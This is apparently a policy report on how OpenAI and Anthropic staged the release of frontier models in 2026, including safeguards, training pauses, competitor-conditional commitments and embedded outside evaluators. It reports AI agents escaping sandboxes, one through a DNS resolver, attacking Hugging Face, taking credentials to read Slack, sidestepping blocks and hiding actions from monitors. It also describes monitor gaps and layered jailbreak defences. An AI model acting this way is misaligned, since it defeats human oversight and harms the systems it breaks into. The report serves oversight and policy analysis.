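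Anthropic kept Fable and Mythos separate in later releases. When version 5.1 came out in September, the general public got Fable, while Mythos remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 kept the same split in November, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore widen access by approving more organizations for Mythos or by letting Fable answer more questions itself. If either change causes trouble, the company can reverse it without withdrawing the model from everyone.

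### What OpenAI put around Astra

OpenAI made Astra generally available on 3 September, two days after confirming that it met the company's Critical threshold for hacking. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses more advanced work, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Vetted defenders can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI first offered to a small group.

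In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write such demonstrations, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks that organizations use to test their own defenses, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore closer to Anthropic's than the words "general release" suggest.

OpenAI's safeguards cover both malicious users and harmful actions that nobody asked for:

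- **Refusals:** OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that appear high-risk.
- **Misuse filters:** A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower AI system decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, detectors also watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it.
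- **Account enforcement:** OpenAI can restrict or ban users who repeatedly seek dangerous help, even if each request looks acceptable.
- **Vetted access:** Organizations and individuals have to verify who they are, and individual users of Daybreak Blue must turn on stronger account security.
- **Misalignment monitoring:** When Astra uses tools, another system reads its reasoning and checks its actions. It can pause or end a task that seems to go beyond what the user wanted.
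- **Internal security:** OpenAI encrypts copies of the model, isolates risky work and requires alignment tests before wider use by staff.

The misalignment monitor has some gaps. It runs alongside Astra instead of approving each action first, so Astra may do damage before the monitor reacts. Some programming connections also don't identify which requests belong to the same conversation, so OpenAI can warn customers about those requests but cannot automatically stop the task.

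Refusals improved most in biology. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. But half of the attacks came from an AI attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had also learned to refuse unfamiliar attacks.

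The lower refusal rate for hacking, 91.5%, shows why OpenAI needs several layers. Suppose an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

If the filters then caught 95% of successful attempts, the chance of at least one getting through in ten tries would fall to about 4%. Over 100 tries, it would rise to about 35%. The 95% figure is illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, but persistent attackers have an advantage unless OpenAI notices them and closes their accounts.

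### The evidence that Astra was better aligned

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several new tests. In the table below, lower numbers are better. The first two tests used the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI built both after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around another AI that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
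| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did so with the instructions that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful for judging the effect on customers. Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra without instructions on when to ask permission, but less than three times as often with the default instructions. Much of Astra's advantage therefore came in a setting that ordinary users would not encounter. A 3% rate would still be worrying for a model that can send email and make purchases, although OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes and expects fewer in normal use.

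OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work gave a similar overall result, with about half as many serious flags for Astra. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. In one case, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

The AI Security Institute's tests were less favorable. In its simulated hacking tasks, Astra often asked for permission before doing something out of bounds, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a test without failures does not prove that a model will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes remaining failures more difficult to detect.

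Together, the tests give good reason to believe that Astra behaved better than Sol in the situations OpenAI examined, but they don't show that releasing Astra was safer than releasing Sol. A model that misbehaves half as often can still be more dangerous if it is much better at breaking into other systems when it does misbehave.

### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model at the Critical level to have safeguards during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and company leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. On the public evidence, OpenAI followed its procedure.

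It is much harder to tell whether the risk was low enough. OpenAI considered three possible hacking disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of power stations or other infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. The system card describes protections against all three but does not give the remaining probability of any of them.

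Supporters of the release can point to unusually extensive testing. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with more information than ordinary users would have, including which layer of safeguards had blocked each request. None found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to be useful. One part of OpenAI's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips. Keeping Astra private would also have had drawbacks, because defenders need capable tools before attackers have them.

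Critics can object that OpenAI judged its own product against requirements it developed while preparing the model for sale. Its internal testers found new jailbreaks that helped with attacks. OpenAI added protections against them but was still testing those protections against new and modified attacks. Some of the outside work was also rushed, since Apollo Research had only three days.

The safety case for releasing Astra is stronger on misuse than on misaligned behavior. A malicious user has to get past the refusals and filters without losing their account, and outside experts tested several of those layers by attacking them directly. Protection against misaligned behavior depends more on Astra's good conduct, and the most independent tests of that conduct were either too brief to be conclusive or found serious problems in simulations. OpenAI probably had enough evidence to begin a supervised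 release to selected users. It had much less evidence that an immediate release to the whole public was safe enough, and its framework did not require it to explain why it skipped the supervised stage for most of Astra's abilities.

### How the releases compare

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to release | Six weeks from first internal use to restricted release | Nine weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview | 27 days after OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, and 2 days after it confirmed one |
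| Who had access | 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations | Everyone for Fable 5; Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 | Everyone for the standard version; vetted defenders for advanced hacking work |
| Main safeguards | A small group of users and terms limiting use to cybersecurity | Classifiers, answers from a weaker model, and 30-day records | Refusals, filters, account enforcement and misalignment monitoring |
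| What remained unresolved | How far ahead the model was, and what would justify wider access | How serious a jailbreak should be before a company withdraws a model | How to show that the remaining risk is low enough, and how much the monitors miss |

Anthropic's slower path had the clear advantage that partners could repair software while the company worked on filters. In the month before the June launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. OpenAI had a clearer formal reason to hold Astra back, because its own framework required more protection. Neither company published a measurable condition in advance for moving from one group of users to the next.

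### Releasing in stages or all at once

OpenAI made the general case for gradual release in its 2023 plans for artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people. It wanted to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that humanity would have more than one chance to get the technology right. Governments and the public would also have time to adapt while mistakes still did relatively little harm.

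Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to build a safe superintelligence as their first and only product, rather than release a series of weaker models first. With nothing else to sell, the company would not have to rush out a new model every few months or divert its researchers to customers' complaints. Competitors would also have less to copy.

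Gradual release has an advantage that private testing can't easily match, which is the amount of use it produces. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 sessions. If a small group of partners runs 10,000 sessions, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen even once:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions and the public runs 10 million, it should happen about 100 times. The company will probably learn about the problem, but only after it has harmed some users. That may be acceptable if the model deletes a file, but not if it helps someone start an epidemic. Intermediate stages let the company find the more common problems before it exposes everyone to the rare ones.

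Releasing a model in stages doesn't help much if each new model is far more capable than the last. On one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra succeeded ten times as often as its predecessor, so experience with the earlier model was a limited guide to Astra. Public releases can also make the race between companies worse, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. It promised to change its approach significantly if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but gave no measure for deciding when that had happened.

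Keeping a system private until it is finished avoids some of these problems, but the model can still escape, be stolen or cause harm outside the company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research model. Privacy also creates new problems, because outsiders would have little chance to find errors in the developer's safety work, and the rest of the world would have no experience with anything similar when the system appeared.

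In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever gave more weight to releasing AI gradually than he had before, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He added that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would still release it gradually.

Whether staged release is the better choice depends mainly on whether people can recover from a failure. With today's models they usually can, and gradual release provides information that no laboratory can produce by itself. A superintelligence might cause irreversible harm even if only 50 organizations had access to it. Successful releases of weaker models would be useful but insufficient evidence of its safety, because it might behave differently once it surpassed the people supervising it.

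In either case, a company should decide what would justify the next stage before it begins the current one. For a model like Mythos Preview, it might require partners to repair the most serious flaws they had found, and skilled testers to spend several weeks attacking the public safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It should also decide which discoveries would make it go back a stage. The company would still need to use judgment, but written conditions would make it harder to widen access just because a competitor had released something.

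### A stricter test for open weights

Nearly all of these stages depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. Users can then run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. For Astra, that would remove most of the safeguards OpenAI cited when it approved the release. The gap between 2.4% and 92% on exploit demonstrations also shows how much ability a model can retain while almost always refusing to use it.

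Developers should test an open model in the form that a capable attacker would create. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold and added little to what other open models could already do.

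A developer should also leave a larger margin below the threshold than it would for a hosted model, because people will keep finding better ways to use the weights for years, with tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may still protect against misuse after publication, because an attacker then has to train the missing knowledge into the model instead of drawing out knowledge that is already there. This works better for specialized biology than for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

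The main argument against a strict test is that restricting one model may achieve little if others are nearly as good. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned in June that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

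If Uren is right, governments and companies should repair their software quickly and not count on restrictions to last. But even a few months' delay helps while they do so, and publishing the weights of a leading model would end that delay immediately. A developer could instead offer the model as a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights after defenders have caught up. Neither Fable 5 nor Astra would have passed a strict test for open weights when it was released, and publishing Fable's weights would have given everyone Mythos.

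## Holding back when competitors do not

A company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers, researchers and investors to companies that carry on. Everyone shares the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, and it may be small if competitors are building something just as dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company might prefer a world in which they all slowed down, yet each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

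*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole field, but they did not call for a pause.

### Five developers at 2% each

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the problem is hard. Suppose five developers each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

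1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer stops and the other four continue, the chance is:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

The developer that stops therefore bears the whole loss from stopping but removes only 1.8 percentage points of risk, which is its marginal risk. Each of the five developers can truthfully call its own share small, but if all five go ahead for that reason, the world faces a risk of almost one in ten.

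A lone pause could also backfire. If the paused company's customers and staff moved to the other four, and the extra money and haste raised each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total would be back where it started:

1 − 0.975^4 ≈ 9.6%

Any larger increase would leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused. But if the pause persuaded one more company to stop, and the other three stayed at 2%, the total would fall to about 5.9%. The value of one company's pause therefore depends heavily on how its competitors respond.

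Real risks are also correlated. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests built by the same supplier, and companies copy each other's training methods. If all five models shared one flaw that would lead to the same disaster, the total risk might be close to 2%, and one company's decision to stop would hardly change it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Later versions of Anthropic's policy specified what the company's 2023 promise to pause could involve. Anthropic would withdraw a model from customers if even temporary measures could not make it safe enough, and would delete the model's weights if the company could not protect them.

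The promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. Many readers took the promise as unconditional.

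Anthropic had promised to stop until it met its own safeguard requirements, and at first it was able to keep that promise. It introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, at what Anthropic says was a reasonable cost. The next levels looked much harder. Anthropic had not yet defined most of the safeguards for them, and it might be unable to meet the requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting weights against the most capable state hackers. RAND considered its highest standard of security "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

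In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher requirements were very hard for one company to meet. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

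### The three scenarios in Appendix A

In Appendix A of its current policy, Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limits of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
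| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as well as those competitors | Does not apply if even one competitor falls short |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Includes no promise to delay |

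The appendix leaves out the most troublesome situation, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor that takes few precautions. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. This case is also likely, because a single careless company is enough to rule out the second scenario. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

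The commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead could still matter, since a company with a clear lead risks the least by waiting. But Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its competitors keep secret. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and a competitor might have thought itself ahead during that time. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies.

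In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other situations, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This lets the company be cautious but gives outsiders few commitments to hold it to.

Anthropic faces firmer rules when it argues from marginal risk. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to continue partly because others would pose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which two executives can otherwise approve alone.

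This check is useful because the people most exposed to commercial pressure can't accept the argument on their own. But neither the board nor the trust has a limit to apply. In the five-developer example, each company's board could approve its own 1.8 points of marginal risk without breaking these rules.

### What OpenAI and Google reserve the right to do

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

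The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the competitor's level, but it could still allow a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and a reckless competitor's scored 40, OpenAI could go down to 41 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore more important. But that condition becomes easier to satisfy as the competitor's release does more damage, because weakening OpenAI's safeguards then adds less to the overall risk.

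The clause applies to what a competitor has released, so OpenAI can't invoke it because it expects one to be reckless. That is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which covered competitors that were only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI may change the clause as it rewrites the framework.

Google was the least specific. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework presented the company's protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant companies offered similar protection. Google added that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It did not attach conditions like OpenAI's, such as a public announcement or a promise to stay safer than the competitor.

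All three companies can thus require less of themselves if others take more risk, but they differ a great deal in what they say publicly about when they would do so. A reader can check whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment and can read Anthropic's reasoning in its Risk Reports, but would have trouble telling when Google had decided that the rest of the industry was doing too little.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

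Anthropic argues that pausing alone would harm more than Anthropic itself. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer's models gradually fall behind, and it loses the ability to do safety research on the systems that matter most, along with some of its influence on governments and the industry. By the time someone builds a truly dangerous system, the people most worried about it may be working on outdated ones.

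Pachocki gives some support to the part about research. He argues in *An Alien Mind* that advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been closely linked to advances in AI itself. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only after companies had built models that reason in writing. A company that stopped building new models in 2022 would have missed this.

The argument is weaker for a company that stops scaling but keeps its existing models. A pause of a few months need not stop safety research, because the company's researchers could keep studying those models and would have more computing power to do so. When OpenAI was short of secure computing environments in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work into them first.

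A more basic difficulty is that every developer can make Anthropic's argument. If five companies each believe they are more careful than the average competitor, all five will conclude that the world is safer if they continue. Some of them must be wrong, and none can judge impartially.

Critics also objected that the February revision made the policy no longer binding. A promise that lapses when competitors press ahead will lapse just when the company is most tempted to break it. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without fixed points that force a decision, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm.

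Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, led the work on the new version and defended it in a personal post. He wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not match them, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking its commitments were firmer. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

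Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to commit itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This is a fair objection to a promise to stop indefinitely, but it is less convincing against unilateral promises in general. Anthropic still makes some, such as a promise to keep its ASL-3 protections.

The old policy probably would not have forced Anthropic into a long pause, because the company could have used the footnote or rewritten the requirements. But using the footnote would have meant announcing that the world was in serious danger, which would have been embarrassing and perhaps useful. Under the new policy, Anthropic makes a similar admission in a regular report, which may be more honest but is easier to overlook.

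### OpenAI's two pauses

Until the summer of 2026, these questions were theoretical. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

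OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had not directly prompted its new safeguards but had made them more urgent. Another reason was Astra's possible Critical rating, which called for a halt under OpenAI's framework.

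When OpenAI described this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Holding back the largest run is a more substantial restraint than a two-week stop, because it gives up progress the company had already planned, and OpenAI set no end date.

Anthropic did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might make such a pause necessary. The claim was risky because Claude models had already broken into real companies' systems during tests. Within weeks, Anthropic concluded that those incidents were partly an alignment failure.

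The first pause did not keep OpenAI from launching a leading model, Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in training escaped containment again. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent was working on an information-search task and was not supposed to have internet access. The agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

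OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes only weeks earlier, so the escape showed that the repairs were incomplete. Detection had improved much more. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted a human reviewer three minutes later, whereas in July the agents had operated outside their sandbox for days. OpenAI rated the new incident as less serious than the earlier ones, but for the second time it stopped training and testing its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

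Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI used it to move training offline and to have teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defenses, which the company fixed, and one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

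Reuters reports only that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models, so it is unclear whether this included the large run that OpenAI held back in August. OpenAI had said that it would not restart the run behind the September escape but would begin a new one with more alignment training. The August run may have started in October, or OpenAI may have replaced it with something else.

Outsiders also can't fully judge the repairs. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified this.

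### Pachocki's call for voluntary slowdowns

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in an essay of 6 September that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", and writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

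A shared safety bar is a level of evidence that every developer has to reach before continuing. Pachocki wants policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become industry-wide requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This would address the collective action problem, because a company that stopped to meet the bar would know that its competitors had to meet it too. In the five-developer example, a bar that cut each company's risk from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the total from 9.6% to about 2.5%, and no company would have to give up its place in the race.

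Pachocki also says the best argument for continuing quickly is that other people's AI systems will soon be able to break into most infrastructure, so defenders need capable, aligned AI to secure it in time. He doesn't think this justifies recklessness. But it means a pause would sacrifice some safety as well as money, and would sacrifice the most when less careful developers are close behind.

The essay shows how hard it is for a leading company to follow its own advice. Pachocki does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI concentrates on automating that research because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the company published an account of its progress toward automation at the same time as the essay. This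 is the behavior one would expect in a collective action problem, though a critic could also call it hypocrisy.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay urging companies to slow down, and major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, 14 September). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, all four of the largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

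Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one, and none of these reports describes a common limit that the companies agreed to obey. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed out that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. When the statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, though. The article also mentions a suspicion that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to change the rules.

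In late September, Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the setup of some of its training environments and paused nonessential training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work toward, and was still turning its early guidelines into a framework. A proposal like this could eventually become a shared standard, but in September it was one company's opinion.

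### Two weeks and a year

How much a pause costs depends mainly on its length. AISI's estimate of how fast AI hacking ability was growing in early 2026 gives a rough idea. If the length of task that a competitor's models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the competitor improves by these amounts while another company stands still:

| Length of pause | Growth in the competitor's task length |
|---|---|
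| Two weeks | About 7% |
| Six months | About 2.4-fold |
| One year | Almost sixfold |

A leader that stops for two weeks will probably still be a leader, but one that stops for a year almost certainly won't be unless its competitors stop too. Hacking is only one ability, and the paused company might catch up quickly by learning from what others had done, but the difference between 7% over two weeks and sixfold over a year is too large for either caveat to matter much.

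OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. The company stopped important work twice in three months, accepted what it called great cost and delays, and still released Astra in between. Other companies facing a serious incident will find it harder to argue that competition prevents them from stopping for two weeks.

These episodes provide little evidence for or against Anthropic's argument, which concerns a pause long enough for less careful developers to take the lead. Nobody could have overtaken OpenAI by much in two weeks. The pauses were also partial, since customers could still use OpenAI's products and some research continued. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to act, because its agents had just attacked another company and its own framework required a halt for Astra. A company with a profitable model, no recent incident and only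 a theoretical worry about alignment would be under much less pressure to stop, and its investors might press it to continue. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, according to a report by The Information quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

The September escape also shows a weakness of short pauses. Two weeks was long enough for OpenAI to repair many of the flaws it knew about but not to find all the others. Solving alignment would probably take much longer than securing a network. Engineers can test whether an agent can reach the internet, but Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. If a company promised to wait until it understood this, it might have to wait for years.

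Companies could make different promises for short stops and longer pauses. A developer could commit unconditionally to a short stop after a serious escape, or when it can't rule out that a model has crossed its highest threshold. It would resume only after outsiders had checked the repairs. OpenAI has already shown that a leading company can survive such a stop, but not that it can survive waiting for an outside check. For longer pauses, a developer could state how much of its lead it would give up alone, and what evidence of restraint by its competitors would persuade it to wait longer. Anthropic's Appendix A contains the beginnings of such a promise, but it would need to cover what happens when a careless competitor is close behind.

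## Who outside the company can check or stop a release

The clearest case of an outsider stopping a release came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic had to suspend it for everyone. Companies made most other release decisions themselves. Outside reviewers now see much more of how companies make these decisions than they did a year ago, but they still can't overturn them.

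### Who decides inside each company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The committee has more power than most board committees because of agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let it restructure in 2025. The agreements allow the committee to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The group considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

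On paper, this is the strongest internal check at any of the three leading companies. But directors depend on staff to tell them when to use it, and the staff who did this work have moved. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's duties to other groups.

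Anthropic leaves the decision to release a model to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the co-founder Sam McCandlish. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward, and need approval from both only when the decision relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of the board, so they could change who runs Anthropic, but that would be a slow way to stop a particular model.

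Anthropic also lets staff complain anonymously if they think the company is breaking its policy. At least one executive who receives the complaints must not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Google DeepMind's reviewers all work inside the company. The 2025 version of Google's framework named three councils that might approve a response to a dangerous model. Google's management and its parent company, Alphabet, could overrule the councils. Google has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or to the nonprofit committee at OpenAI.

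### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company, such as whether its monitors cover every use or how staff respond to an alarm.

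In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Both companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do.

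OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behavior of AI models), and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). None of the evaluators at either company can block a release.

| Evaluator | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access like that of the company's risk assessors | Its findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can redact certain categories of information, and decides what falls into them |
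| METR at OpenAI | Sample versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some of the researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
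| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and safety-case documents | Its findings on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models in training | Some of its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR began a large assessment of Anthropic before its staff moved in. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and could question the researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

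In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The assessment revealed that the private version also said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. This was an important omission from the public version because twice the usual rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

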